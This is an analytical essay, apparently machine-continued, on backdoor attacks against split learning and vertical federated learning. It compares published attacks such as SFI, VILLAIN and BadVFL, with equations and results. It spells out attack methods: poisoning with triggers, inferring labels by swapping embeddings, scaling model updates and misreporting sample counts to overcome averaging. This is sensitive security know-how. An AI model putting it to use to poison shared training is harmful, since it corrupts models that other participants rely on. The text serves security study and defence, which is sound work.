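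In their calibration, two malicious steps were enough to implant the backdoor, and it took 27 honest steps in a row to bring it to the edge of failure, which they set at a 50% success rate. Their mathematical model assumes that a single malicious step during this time restores the backdoor completely. It therefore disappears only after 28 consecutive honest steps. If each step goes to an honest participant with probability $q$, the expected wait is

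$$\frac{1-q^{28}}{(1-q)\,q^{28}}$$

steps. This comes to about 181 steps when 90% of participants are honest and 2,580 when 80% are. When only half are honest, it exceeds 500 million. The assumption of complete restoration favours the attacker, but the experiment with half the participants malicious agrees with the general picture. The success rate dipped at times and recovered each time, and it stood at 99.5% after 10,000 steps.

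The figure of 27 steps probably does not apply to split learning. In the ten-client CIFAR-10 relay, each client has about 5,000 images, and one pass through them in batches of 100 takes 50 steps. If 27 steps were enough there, one honest turn would remove the backdoor. This is unlikely, because Sheybani and colleagues found near-100% rates on several networks with attackers at random positions. Their malicious clients trained for whole turns in every round, which probably implants a backdoor much more deeply than two steps do.

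Backdoors also fade when a network learns new classes. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, implanted three standard backdoors in a ResNet-18 while it learned the first of five tasks from CIFAR-10. All three failed after two or three further tasks. Honest clients in a relay mostly train on the same classes as the attacker, so their updates should disturb the network less.

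The same researchers then designed attacks that did survive. They looked for neurons that matter to the network's task and whose weights barely change during later training, and tied the trigger to those. In one test, the weights of 200 such neurons changed by 0.05 on average over four more tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 randomly chosen neurons. During training, one of these attacks only requires altering the loss function, which a malicious client can do in the U-shaped form. But most of the neurons are on the server, where the client can't inspect them, so it would have to look for stable ones in a copy of the network that it trained itself. Neither Rieger and colleagues nor Sheybani and colleagues tried such an attack.

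## What does an auxiliary model add to the attack?

The relay attacks described so far needed only poisoned images and false labels. Rieger and colleagues suggest that a malicious client can also use an auxiliary model to make its backdoor persist in the layers that victims hold. They take the idea from *How to backdoor split learning* by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), which presents one attack by a malicious client and another by a malicious server. Its abstract claims only that the auxiliary model makes "the client model" more sensitive to triggered samples. It doesn't mention persistence or specify whose client model this is.

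### Two ways to label the poisoned samples

In the client-side attack, the malicious client adds a trigger to some of its own training samples. According to Shabbir and colleagues, a client that holds the labels also replaces the true label with the target label, but if the server holds the labels, the client can't do this, so it first uses label inference (working out labels from what the server sends back) to choose which samples to alter.

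Shabbir and colleagues don't specify which samples the client then chooses. The obvious choice is samples that already have the target label, which would make this a clean-label attack. With ten equally common classes, only a tenth of a client's samples have that label, so the client could poison at most 10% of its data. Two such clients among ten of equal size could poison at most 2% of all data. The network can also recognise a triggered bird as a bird without using the trigger, so ordinary training does little to make it learn the trigger.

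Rieger and colleagues write that earlier client-side attacks assumed clients without labels, and they cite an attack on vertical split learning. If Shabbir and colleagues are right, this claim is too broad, because the 2023 attack also covers clients with labels. The 2023 paper's abstract supports them, since it mentions two labelling methods for different applications. A malicious client can therefore write false labels outside U-shaped split learning too, although it controls the loss only in the U-shaped form.

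### How the auxiliary model works

*Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by the same group, gives the equations for an auxiliary model used in a server-side attack called SFI ("steal, finetune, implant"). The malicious server trains a surrogate client, or "shadow model", on its own small labelled data set. The server draws a white square on some of the samples and changes their labels to $y_t$. It also gives every sample a second label $b$, which is 1 if the square is present and 0 if it isn't.

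Training the surrogate client $g$ then involves two losses:

1. The surrogate client turns a sample into an embedding, $z = g(x)$.
2. The server model predicts the class from $z$. The classification loss is $L(f_s(z), y)$, with $y = y_t$ for triggered samples.
3. The auxiliary model $a$ receives the same embedding and predicts whether the sample contains the trigger. Its loss is $L(a(z), b)$.
4. The gradients of both losses change the surrogate client's weights.

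Yu and colleagues introduce the second loss as the auxiliary model's, but its gradient also has to reach the surrogate client. Otherwise the auxiliary model would get better at detecting triggers in the embeddings, but the triggers themselves would not become easier to detect.

A malicious client could apply the same method to its own layers. The server already sends it the gradient of the classification loss at the cut layer. The client can compute the auxiliary gradient itself, because the auxiliary model needs only the embedding and $b$, and add the two:

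$$\nabla_{\theta_c} = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_c}\right)^{\top}\left(\nabla_z L_{\text{class}} + \mu\,\nabla_z L_{\text{aux}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. The server doesn't have to cooperate and never sees the auxiliary model.

The linear example from earlier shows why this helps. The attacker's client model passes the trigger on with strength $w$, the server gives it weight $k$, and the backdoor fires when $kw > 1$. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.1. Triggered and clean embeddings then differ by only 0.1, and the server has to learn a weight above 10. The auxiliary loss is lower when the two kinds of embedding are further apart, so minimizing it increases $w$. Once $w$ reaches 1, any server weight above 1 is enough.

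The server also learns faster. For a triggered sample, the gradient for $k$ is the gradient for the score multiplied by $w$, so each step is ten times as large at $w = 1$ as at $w = 0.1$. Since $k$ also has only a tenth as far to move, a server starting from $k = 0$ would need roughly a hundredth as many steps, assuming the score's gradient stays about the same.

An attacker could instead poison more samples. Yu and colleagues call this the most direct way to increase sensitivity, but warn that it reduces clean accuracy, particularly when the attacker has little data. The auxiliary loss needs no extra false class labels. It would also act on triggered samples that the network already classifies correctly, so it might help most in the clean-label case, but this is a conjecture because SFI relabels all its triggered samples.

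The term "auxiliary model" can cause confusion because Shabbir and colleagues also describe SplitAUM, an attack in which a client uses an "auxiliary model" for a different purpose, to infer the server's labels.

### SFI's three stages

Unlike a malicious client, a malicious server controls the server model but can't put triggers into anyone's training data. Honest clients also control the layers that will process the trigger, so SFI tries to make those layers imitate a surrogate client that already responds to the trigger.

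In the first stage, "steal", the clients and the server train normally. Whenever one client finishes and the next takes over, the server holds its own model fixed and trains the surrogate client and the auxiliary model. By then the server model has learned from all the clients' data, so the surrogate client can learn more with it than from the server's few samples alone. At the end of this stage, the surrogate client still performs poorly on both clean and triggered inputs.

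In the second stage, "finetune", the server corrects this by training the surrogate client, the server model and the auxiliary model together on its own samples, without involving the clients.

In the third stage, "implant", the server freezes both the server model and the surrogate client and drops the auxiliary model. It trains a discriminator $d$, a network that tries to tell the surrogate client's embeddings $z_g$ from those of the real clients, $z_c$. The losses for the discriminator and for the clients' layers are

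$$L_d = \log\big(1-d(z_g)\big) + \log d(z_c), \qquad L_c = \log\big(1-d(z_c)\big).$$

Minimising $L_d$ pushes the discriminator's output towards 1 for the surrogate client and towards 0 for real clients. Minimising $L_c$ trains the real clients to produce embeddings that the discriminator classifies as the surrogate's. The clients do this unknowingly, because they apply whatever gradients the server returns. The server still sends them gradients from the ordinary classification loss as well. An earlier attack of this type omitted that loss, so clean accuracy fell sharply at first, which could have exposed the attacker.

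Yu and colleagues tested SFI with ten clients and a ResNet-18 cut after its first block of layers:

| Data set | Server's own samples (with trigger) | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 (50) | 99.1% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| FMNIST | 750 or 1,250 (50) | 92.6% | 87.5% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 (100) | 93.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
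| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 (100) | 56.1% | 51.4% | 91.2% |

The paper gives the number of FMNIST samples as 750 in the introduction and 1,250 in the list of settings. Either way, the attacker needs very little data. The 50 triggered digits are less than 0.1% of the MNIST training set.

The network made more than six times as many errors on clean MNIST images under attack, so Yu and colleagues are generous in calling the effect on clean accuracy limited. They found that giving the server more data reduced this damage. It also weakened the backdoor, because they kept the number of triggered samples constant, which lowered the poison rate in the server's data.

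The CIFAR-10 success rate also depends on the target label. Yu and colleagues give results for every pair of true class and target label. Averaged over the other nine classes, success ranged from about 76% to 92% across targets, with a mean of about 86%. The headline figure of 91.8% is for the target that worked best.

High success on CIFAR-10 is still notable, because a year earlier Tajalli and colleagues had attacked from the server and mostly failed on harder images. The linear example can't explain this success, because clean data never change $w$ in that example. Real filters that respond to a white square also respond to ordinary bright shapes, so clients that learn to encode those shapes as the surrogate client does may also encode the square as it does.

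### An eight per cent gain on one data set

Yu and colleagues ran SFI on MNIST with and without the auxiliary model. They report that it improved the attack by about 8%, with little effect on clean accuracy. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the full attack reached 92.8%, the version without an auxiliary model reached about 85% under the first reading and 86% under the second.

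Most of the attack's success therefore came from the other parts of SFI. The auxiliary model could contribute more on harder images, where triggered and clean embeddings are more difficult to separate, but Yu and colleagues don't report this comparison for CIFAR-10. They also report no repeated runs. A single 8-point difference is modest evidence that the auxiliary model helps, given that results differed by 13 points between two computers in the relay experiments of Sheybani and colleagues.

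The choice of target label matters at least as much on MNIST, where average success ranged from about 86% to 97% across the ten targets. Both runs presumably used the same target, so this variation probably doesn't explain the 8% gain, but the gain could be different for another target.

The position of the cut also matters. When Yu and colleagues moved it to before the first block, leaving the clients with fewer layers, the success rate fell by 1.7 to 5.0 points on all four data sets. They suggest that a client model with more layers has more room to encode the trigger. The ResNet-18 head in Rieger and colleagues' main experiments ends close to this earlier cut and has only one convolution, so an auxiliary model might achieve less there.

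### Whose client model becomes more sensitive?

SFI shows that a backdoor can reach layers run by honest clients who have never seen the trigger. However, the attack depends on choosing the gradients that every client receives, which only the server can do. In the third stage, the server uses these gradients to reshape the clients' layers. A malicious client can influence other clients' gradients only indirectly, through its effect on the server model. The auxiliary model plays no part in the third stage, so it never acts on honest clients' layers directly.

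Yu and colleagues added the auxiliary model because copying the surrogate client's behaviour into the real clients' layers loses information. If the surrogate client is extra sensitive, more of the response survives the copying. A malicious client in a relay avoids this loss because the next client receives its exact weights. Its backdoor may fade as honest clients continue training, and a stronger response might then last longer, but the SFI experiments don't test this.

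All ten clients in SFI also use the same client model, and Yu and colleagues measure the attack's success through that model, so their experiments can't show whether a backdoor transfers between clients with different layers.

It is less clear whether the client-side attack in *How to backdoor split learning* used an auxiliary model. The abstract introduces the auxiliary model straight after the server-side attack, as an addition to "the attack framework", in the singular, but two sentences later it refers to "both proposed attack frameworks". The auxiliary model could therefore belong to the server-side attack alone or to both. Shabbir and colleagues describe it as part of both and write that it enhances the client-side attack's "persistence", but they support the claim about persistence only by saying that it makes the model more sensitive to the trigger. Rieger and colleagues go further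 and connect the auxiliary model with persistence in victims' layers.

The abstract gives neither the number of clients nor the client model used to measure success. Shabbir and colleagues classify the experiments as having several clients, but this is weak evidence because they also classify SFI as having a single client and no public code, although Yu and colleagues trained ten clients and linked to their code. If the 2023 experiments also used one client model for all clients, the victims had no separate layers in which the backdoor could fail.

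The linear example suggests that the effect of an auxiliary model depends on where the victim's layers come from. In the relay with weight decay, an inherited backdoor that started with $w = 1$ stopped working in the eleventh honest turn. If an auxiliary model had raised the starting $w$ to 3, the backdoor would have lasted until the twenty-first. The advantage would be smaller if the server learned a lower weight to compensate for the stronger signal.

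With private client models, an auxiliary model could make the attack less effective against other clients. Suppose a victim's $w$ is 0.1. An attacker with the same $w$ and no auxiliary model must train the server until $k$ exceeds 10, at which point the backdoor also works through the victim's model. An attacker who has used an auxiliary model to raise its own $w$ to 1 succeeds on its own samples as soon as $k$ exceeds 1. If $k$ is 3 when training ends, the backdoor works for the attacker, but the victim's triggered input scores $-1 + 0.3 = -0.7$ and doesn't receive the target label.

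## How does a trigger vector work, and whose models must it pass through?

With a trigger vector, the attacker writes the trigger directly into the embedding that it sends to the server. Its client model therefore doesn't have to encode a trigger, whereas an auxiliary model works by making the client model encode one more strongly. Rieger and colleagues cite two papers for trigger vectors, and both describe attacks on vertical split learning.

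### Two parties and one prediction

In the earlier example, a bank and an online shop build a credit model together. The bank knows which customers repaid their loans, so it holds the labels and runs the server model. For each prediction, the bank joins its own embedding $z_b$ with the shop's embedding $z_a$.

A malicious shop can choose a vector $v$ and send it instead of $z_a$ for some customers who repaid. The server model then learns to associate $v$ with repayment. Later, when someone the shop wants to help applies for a loan, the shop sends $v$ again. The bank's client model never processes a trigger, and if $v$ replaces the whole embedding, the attack doesn't use the shop's client model either.

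The two papers arrange the parties slightly differently. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses two clients, each with half of the features, and a separate server that holds only the labels. In *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024; online October 2023), the label holder also has features, as the bank does. In both, the server combines one honest embedding with one from the attacker.

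If the shop sends $v$ for customers who defaulted, the server learns to associate $v$ with default. The shop can't see or change the labels, so it first has to identify customers who repaid.

A small model helps explain how the attacker does this. In it, the server adds the two parties' evidence, $s = b + a$, and predicts repayment with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. For a typical repayer, each party contributes $+2$, so $s = 4$ and $p = 0.982$. For a typical defaulter, each contributes $-2$, so $s = -4$ and $p = 0.018$.

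### Finding samples with the target label

Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows one sample with the target label. It infers the labels of other samples by swapping embeddings:

1. When sample $i$ comes up in training, the attacker sends its real embedding and records the gradient $g_i$ that the server returns.
2. The next time sample $i$ comes up, the attacker sends the embedding of the known target-label sample instead and records the new gradient $\hat g_i$.
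3. It concludes that sample $i$ has the target label if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat g_i \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \le \theta \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert g_i \rVert \le \mu,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector and $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds.

The gradient's length reveals the label because it grows with the server's error. In the credit model, the shop receives $(p - y)\,w_a$, where $y$ is 1 for a repayer and 0 for a defaulter, and $w_a$ stands for the server's weights on the shop's embedding. Swapping a known repayer's embedding into another repayer's record leaves the error at 0.018. Swapping it into a defaulter's record gives $s = -2 + 2 = 0$, which raises the error from 0.018 to 0.5 and makes the gradient 28 times as long.

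The threshold $\mu$ excludes samples that the server already gets wrong. For example, a defaulter's purchases may look very reliable, with $b = -2$ and $a = +3$, so the server wrongly predicts repayment with an error of 0.73. The swap lowers the error to 0.5, so the ratio is only 0.68 and the defaulter could be mistaken for a repayer. The threshold excludes this sample because its long original gradient shows that the server got it wrong.

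Each swap also gives the server false information, so the attacker swaps as little as possible. It trains a small classifier on the results of earlier swaps and tests only the most promising samples, 14 of the 128 in each CIFAR-10 batch. It also varies the embedding it swaps in, since a server might notice identical embeddings for different samples. Between 90% and 96% of the samples this procedure selected had the target label, depending on the data set.

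### The additive trigger

Bai and colleagues do not replace the attacker's embedding when they poison a sample. They add a trigger $E$ to it:

$$\hat e = f_a(x_a) + E, \qquad E = M \otimes (\beta \cdot \Delta).$$

Here $f_a$ is the attacker's client model and $x_a$ is the attacker's share of the sample's features. The mask $M$ is 1 for each embedding element that the trigger changes and 0 elsewhere, and $\otimes$ is element-by-element multiplication. The attacker chooses the elements that vary most from sample to sample, because changes there are harder to notice. $\Delta$ is the repeating pattern $(+\delta, +\delta, -\delta, -\delta, \dots)$, where $\delta$ is the average standard deviation of the chosen elements. The number $\beta$ sets the trigger's strength and is normally 0.4.

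The trigger therefore moves each chosen element by only 0.4 standard deviations, well within its ordinary variation. It works because it moves many elements at once. If $m$ elements varied independently, the server could add them up, giving each the sign it has in the pattern, and the trigger would shift the total by $0.4\sqrt{m}$ of the total's standard deviations. That is 0.8 for four elements, 1.6 for 16 and 3.2 for all 64 elements of the attacker's embedding. The elements of real embeddings are not fully independent, but the estimate fits the experiments, in which success was high on every data set only with 16 or more elements.

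During training, the attacker also randomises the trigger so that the server doesn't overfit to one exact pattern. Each time, it leaves out a few elements and multiplies the rest by a random number between 0.6 and 1.2. After training, it sends the full trigger unscaled. Before the poisoning starts, the attacker trains its own client model with a higher learning rate, which makes the server rely more on the attacker's embedding.

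### Results on six data sets

| Data set | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy under attack | Correctly inferred target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 96.1% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 76.9% | 96.1% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs, ten classes) | 99.6% | 62.8% | 93.2% |
| ImageNette (photographs, ten classes) | 92.8% | 71.5% | 90.4% |
| Bank Marketing (customer records) | 97.8% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
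| Give Me Some Credit (customer records) | 100.0% | 78.4% | 95.2% |

The success rates average 98.1% at a poison rate of 1%. Bai and colleagues define the poison rate as a share of the malicious client's embeddings, but since every client contributes to every sample, it is also 1% of all data. On CIFAR-10, that is about 500 of the 50,000 training images, or a tenth of those with the target label.

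The paper gives no success rate for a clean network, but a control attack that was poor at inferring labels can serve as a substitute baseline. It succeeded between 5% and 18% of the time, so most of the success in the table is due to the backdoor.

The drops in clean accuracy were small, but not all were below one point, contrary to Bai and colleagues' claim. In their own test of side effects, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.7%.

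They also credit the additive trigger with much of the improvement over older methods. With the same label inference, a trigger that overwrote part of the embedding succeeded only 23.7% of the time on CIFAR-10. But that trigger also had only five elements and no randomisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding instead of overwriting.

### Replacing the whole embedding

He and colleagues overwrite the attacker's entire embedding with one constructed vector. They do this for a very small number of target-class samples in training and leave all labels unchanged. The vector is meant to produce the target label whatever the honest party's embedding contains. The attack succeeded up to 94% of the time in experiments on four data sets. This figure is a maximum, so it isn't comparable with the average for the additive trigger.

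In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) start the vector from the point around which similar embeddings cluster most densely. They then lengthen it with a scaling factor to increase its influence on the prediction.

In the credit model, one reason to replace the shop's embedding with the trigger, rather than add the trigger to it, is that the server learns the trigger faster. Let $k$ be the score that the server has learned to give the trigger, starting from zero. Each poisoned repayer raises $k$ in proportion to the server's remaining error. If the shop adds the trigger to a repayer's real embedding, the error is only 0.018, because both parties' evidence already points to repayment, and $k$ barely rises. If the trigger replaces the shop's embedding, the repayer's score falls to 2 and the error rises to 0.119, so the server learns the trigger 6.6 times as fast. If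 the shop could label defaulters as repayers, the error would be 0.982 and $k$ would rise much faster still.

Mistakes in label inference greatly weaken the attack. Suppose $k$ has reached 2 and the shop accidentally sends the vector for a defaulter. That sample pushes $k$ down with a force of 0.5, while a correctly chosen repayer pushes it up with a force of 0.018, so one mistake cancels about 28 correct choices. Real attacks tolerated more mistakes. Bai and colleagues reached 100% on a two-class credit data set with about one mistake for every 20 correct choices. Their server had three layers and could learn more complicated rules than a sum.

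### Evidence against the trigger

When the shop uses the backdoor, the bank's honest evidence still counts. For a typical defaulter it is $-2$, so a vector that replaces the shop's embedding must contribute more than 2. A trigger that the shop adds to its real embedding must contribute more than 4, because the shop's own evidence of $-2$ remains. If the bank's evidence against an applicant is unusually strong, say $-6$, a replacement that contributes 5 fails, although it works for most other applicants. The success rate therefore depends on how much the honest evidence varies from sample to sample.

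More honest parties make the attack harder. The next table splits the same total evidence of $-4$ equally among all parties. It assumes that the attacker adds the trigger to its real embedding, and that the trigger is worth five times what that embedding normally contributes. The last two columns give the success rates that Bai and colleagues measured when they split the features equally among the same number of parties, one of them malicious.

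| Parties | Trigger's contribution | Score in the example | Measured success, CIFAR-10 | Measured success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $+10$ | $+6$ | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| 4 | $+5$ | $+1$ | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| 8 | $+2.5$ | $-1.5$ | 65.6% | 94.9% |
| 16 | $+1.25$ | $-2.75$ | 23.6% | 87.2% |

In the example with $K$ parties, a trigger added to the attacker's usual contribution must contribute more than $K$ times as much as the attacker usually does, and a trigger that replaces it must contribute more than $K-1$ times as much. The measured decline on CIFAR-10 looks similar, although the factor of five is arbitrary. On MNIST the backdoor held up much better. Bai and colleagues write that success remains high with up to eight parties, but with eight parties it was only 59% to 66% on their three sets of photographs.

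Weaker label inference probably contributed to the decline. With 16 parties, only 65% of the CIFAR-10 samples that the attacker selected had the target label, compared with 96% with two. In the example, a swap made a defaulter's gradient 28 times as long with two parties, but only 1.6 times as long with 16, because the attacker then supplies only a sixteenth of the evidence. The smaller change is much harder to tell from ordinary variation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of weaker label inference from that of diluting the trigger itself.

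An attacker's share of the columns is also only a rough measure of its influence. Bai and colleagues always made the middle party malicious, so if they cut the images into adjacent strips, the attacker had the centre, where the object usually is. An attacker with uninformative features would presumably do worse.

The attack's success also depends on how the server combines the embeddings. With two parties on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 98.7% when the server joined the embeddings end to end, 94.9% when it averaged them and 83.0% when it kept the smaller of each pair of numbers. Keeping the smaller number weakens the attack because, wherever the trigger raises an element, a smaller number from the honest party can replace it.

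### Other vertical attacks

Two attacks from 2023 share the name BadVFL. In both, the attacker puts the trigger into its own raw features instead of its embedding. The trigger then has to pass through the attacker's own client model, but not through any other client's.

Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, find target-class samples by comparing the directions of gradients, not their lengths. For a server model with one linear layer, they argue that the gradient of a sample equals the server's weights for its true class, $W_c$. This leaves out the predicted probabilities. The full expression is

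$$\nabla_z L = \sum_j (p_j - y_j)\,W_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The conclusion mostly survives, because the coefficient of $W_c$ is as large as all the other coefficients together. Samples from one class therefore tend to get gradients with similar directions.

The attacker then replaces its features for these samples with those of randomly chosen samples and adds the trigger. The replaced features no longer predict the label, so training pushes the server's model more strongly to learn the trigger, as in the credit model. With two parties and 1% of all data poisoned, the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.0% on film reviews, where the trigger was an inserted word. An older method, which manipulates gradients, succeeded 44.1% and 52.0% of the time.

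The other attack is *BadVFL* (2023), by Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, and wants the network to misclassify samples from the first as the second. It adds noise to target-class training images until their embeddings resemble those of source-class images with the trigger. The server learns to give such embeddings the target label without receiving a poisoned sample from the source class. The attack should be easier when the two classes already have similar embeddings, so the attacker can choose such a pair.

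Malicious parties can also work together. In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), they use generative models to produce varied samples that resemble the target class, which is meant to make the server rely more on the trigger. In the credit model, two colluding parties out of eight have as much influence as one out of four, and their trigger would work where a single party's failed.

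*Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) extends these attacks to graphs, where each sample is a node linked to others. The attacker knows four nodes of the target class and doesn't need to infer labels. It adds an optimised trigger to the attributes of a node and its neighbours. After each pass through the data, it checks whether triggered nodes still have similar embeddings. If they don't, it returns to its previous client model and trigger. With two parties, the attack succeeded at least 99.1% of the time on three data sets. Success fell slightly with three and four parties.

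Yang and colleagues also adapted the additive trigger to graphs and measured success rates between 87.0% and 99.3%. Their results independently confirm that the trigger works with two parties.

### Disagreement about four parties

The older attacks did much worse in the February 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues. It tested them with four parties that held features, using the additive trigger, the replacement vector of He and colleagues, and the BadVFL attack of Naseri and colleagues. On four image datasets, none of the attacks succeeded more than 12% of the time, about the rate expected without a backdoor. Bai and colleagues had reported 98.6% for their own attack on CIFAR-10 with the same number of parties.

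Poor label inference is the most likely explanation. In the retest, the inferred labels were right only about 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, so most of the poisoned samples had labels other than the target and worked against the backdoor. All the attacks in the retest had almost the same label inference accuracy, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used one common inference method instead of the original's embedding swaps. They also assigned image columns to the parties at random and used a simpler server model. The retest is therefore good evidence that these attacks depend on their set-up, but not that they generally fail with four parties.

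Their two-party results also provide little evidence about competition between parties. In these tests, one party appears to have held all the features and the other only the labels, so there were no features from an honest party to counteract the trigger. Even so, the replacement vector succeeded only 70.2% of the time on MNIST.

On Criteo, a data set of ad clicks, every attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the baseline was probably high. The network classified 99.8% of samples with the target label correctly but only 77.5% of all samples, so it must have given the target label to many other samples even without a trigger.

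### An attack without a trigger

Liu and colleagues propose an attack that does not alter training. The attacker follows the protocol and records its own embeddings. It groups them by class, using one known sample per class, and finds the centre of the target class. When it later wants a false prediction, it multiplies this centre by a factor $\eta$, adds random noise and sends the result instead of its real embedding.

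In the credit model, this means sending an exaggerated version of a typical repayer's embedding. With four parties, the three honest ones together contribute $-3$ and the attacker contributes $+\eta$, so the attack works when $\eta$ exceeds 3, the ratio of honest to malicious parties. Liu and colleagues found that most of the improvement in the attack's success came as $\eta$ rose to about this ratio, and that success usually fell beyond twice the ratio. They recommend a value slightly above the ratio.

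With four parties, the attack succeeded between 85% and 94% of the time on the four image datasets. The success rate fell slowly as the number of parties grew, to 70.8% with 28 parties on MNIST and 54.3% with 32 on CINIC-10. The attacker can compensate for a smaller share by increasing $\eta$, but a server could then recognise the attacker's embeddings by their size.

An attacker willing to interfere with training can also increase its share of the influence. In one test on CIFAR-10, where all parties at first used a learning rate of 0.01, raising the attacker's rate to 1 increased the attack's success rate from 50.6% to 98.0%. In another test, adding one layer to the attacker's client model increased the success rate from 85.1% to 99.7%.

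The version without interference isn't strictly a backdoor, because the attacker trains no hidden behaviour into the network. The attacker instead exploits the influence that every party in vertical split learning has over every prediction. A trigger vector increases this influence, but an attacker with a large enough share may not need one.

### Why this doesn't solve the persistence problem

Neither of the two papers that Rieger and colleagues cite makes a backdoor persist in victims' layers. Bai and colleagues aim to backdoor the server's model and assume the attacker has no access to other participants' models. He and colleagues also inject the backdoor into the server's model. *ProtoGuard-SL*, a later defence paper, likewise describes both attacks as planting hidden behaviour on the server's side.

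Honest clients' models change during these attacks because the server also sends them gradients for poisoned samples. But they never receive the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't depend on what they learn about it. Their architecture also seems to matter little. When Bai and colleagues tried five kinds of client model on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed between 95.0% and 98.7%.

In horizontal split learning, where the attacker has no part in a victim's predictions, the victim's own client model would have to produce an embedding close to $v$:

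$$f_{\text{vic}}(\tau(x)) \approx v.$$

Neither attack trains the victim's layers to do this. An attacker with a copy of those layers could search for a pattern $\tau$ that produces such an embedding. In a relay, the attacker has nearly such a copy but doesn't need to search, because an ordinary rectangle already works. When client models are private, the attacker most needs such a pattern but has no copy to use in the search. When client models are averaged, the search is possible, but neither paper attempts it.

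## Does the backdoor survive when client models are averaged?

All clients in split federated learning receive the same averaged client model, so a backdoor that works for one victim works for every victim. However, the averaged model may not respond to the trigger at all, since honest clients contribute most of the average.

### Where the averaging happens

In the design of Thapa and colleagues, the fed server, which does this averaging, sees only the client models. It computes

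$$W^C_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, W^C_{k,t},$$

where $W^C_{k,t}$ is client $k$'s model after round $t$, $n_k$ its number of samples and $n$ the total. A second server, the main server, receives the embeddings and labels and runs the server model.

Thapa and colleagues describe two ways for the main server to train its model. In SFLV1, it processes all clients' embeddings in parallel from the same starting weights and averages the resulting gradients. In SFLV2, it goes through the clients in random order and updates the server model after each one. They proposed SFLV2 because they thought dropping the gradient averaging might improve accuracy. The fed server averages the client models in both versions.

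A malicious client can therefore attack the network in two ways. It can upload a manipulated client model, which goes directly into the average, or it can send embeddings and labels that cause the main server to compute harmful gradients for the server model.

### Dilution

Let $G$ be the client model that everyone receives at the start of a round, and $p = n_a/n$ the attacker's share of the samples. If the attacker returns a model $X$ and each honest client $k$, with share $p_k$, changes $G$ by $\Delta_k$, the new average is

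$$G' = G + p\,(X - G) + \sum_{k\ \text{honest}} p_k \Delta_k.$$

With ten clients of equal size, averaging keeps only a tenth of the attacker's change. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites a study that found attacks with false labels largely ineffective in federated settings because averaging can dilute them.

An attacker who takes part in every round adds a tenth every time, however. Suppose each client takes a single gradient step $-\eta g_k$ per round, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The average is then

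$$G' = \sum_k p_k\,(G - \eta g_k) = G - \eta \sum_k p_k g_k,$$

which is the step that ordinary training would take on all the clients' data pooled together. The server model in SFLV1 follows the same rule. Averaging thus leaves a malicious client with the influence its share of the data would have in a pooled data set. If two of ten clients each put the trigger on a quarter of their images, the network trains as if 5% of a pooled data set carried it. In the relay experiments of Sheybani and colleagues, a rectangle on about that share of all data still succeeded 78% of the time.

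A persistent attacker could therefore probably implant a backdoor in split federated learning too. But the equivalence is exact only when clients take one step per round. When they take many steps between averagings, their models drift apart, and the averaged model can behave differently from any of them.

### Scaling the update

An attacker who can take part in only one round, or who wants quick results, can try to cancel the dilution. In ordinary federated learning, the usual reference for this is *How to backdoor federated learning* by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020). The algebra follows from the averaging rule. An attacker who wants the average to become $X$ submits

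$$W_a = G + \gamma\,(X - G), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{p} = \frac{n}{n_a}.$$

The factor $\gamma$ cancels $p$, so the new average is $X + \sum p_k \Delta_k$. This is close to $X$ late in training, when honest clients change little. In the earlier linear example, one malicious client among ten would raise the average from 0.1 to 0.19 in one round by uploading $w = 1$, but could raise it to 1 by uploading $w = 9.1$.

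If the fed server trusts clients to report their own sample counts, the attacker can also increase $p$ by lying. If ten clients have 5,000 images each and one claims 45,000, it gets half the total weight. The main server could catch this lie, because it receives an embedding for every sample. To protect privacy, Thapa and colleagues also have clients limit the size of their gradients and add noise to them. This doesn't prevent scaling, since each client applies the limit itself and a malicious one can skip it.

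In split federated learning, however, the attacker uploads only the client model. If clients used the small ResNet-18 head from Rieger and colleagues' experiments, scaling would apply to less than 0.1% of the network's weights. The main server calculates the updates to its own layers and accepts no weights from clients.

Sending larger embeddings is a poor substitute. In the linear example, an attacker who sends the trigger as 10 instead of 1 makes the server learn faster at first. But the attacker's own triggered samples get the target label as soon as the server's trigger weight $k$ exceeds 0.1, and learning slows long before $k$ reaches 1, the value needed for a victim's triggered samples to get that label.

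Rieger and colleagues are right that the only weights an attacker can scale are those of the head and tail, but in the U-shaped form it can also scale the update that it causes in the server model. Thapa and colleagues allow for this form in split federated learning too. The main server's gradient is proportional to the one the client sends, so if the attacker multiplies what it sends by ten, the server's update also becomes ten times as large, unless the server limits gradients or uses an optimiser that largely cancels such factors.

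An attacker might also plant a backdoor without changing the server model, by training its client model to give triggered images embeddings like those of ordinary images from the target class. The server already gives such embeddings the label the attacker wants. The gradients it returns for triggered images with false labels push the client model in this direction anyway. The attacker could then scale up the finished client model, and every client would receive it. A single convolution probably can't make a car's embedding look like a bird's, so this should work better when clients run more layers.

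### Which route does more damage?

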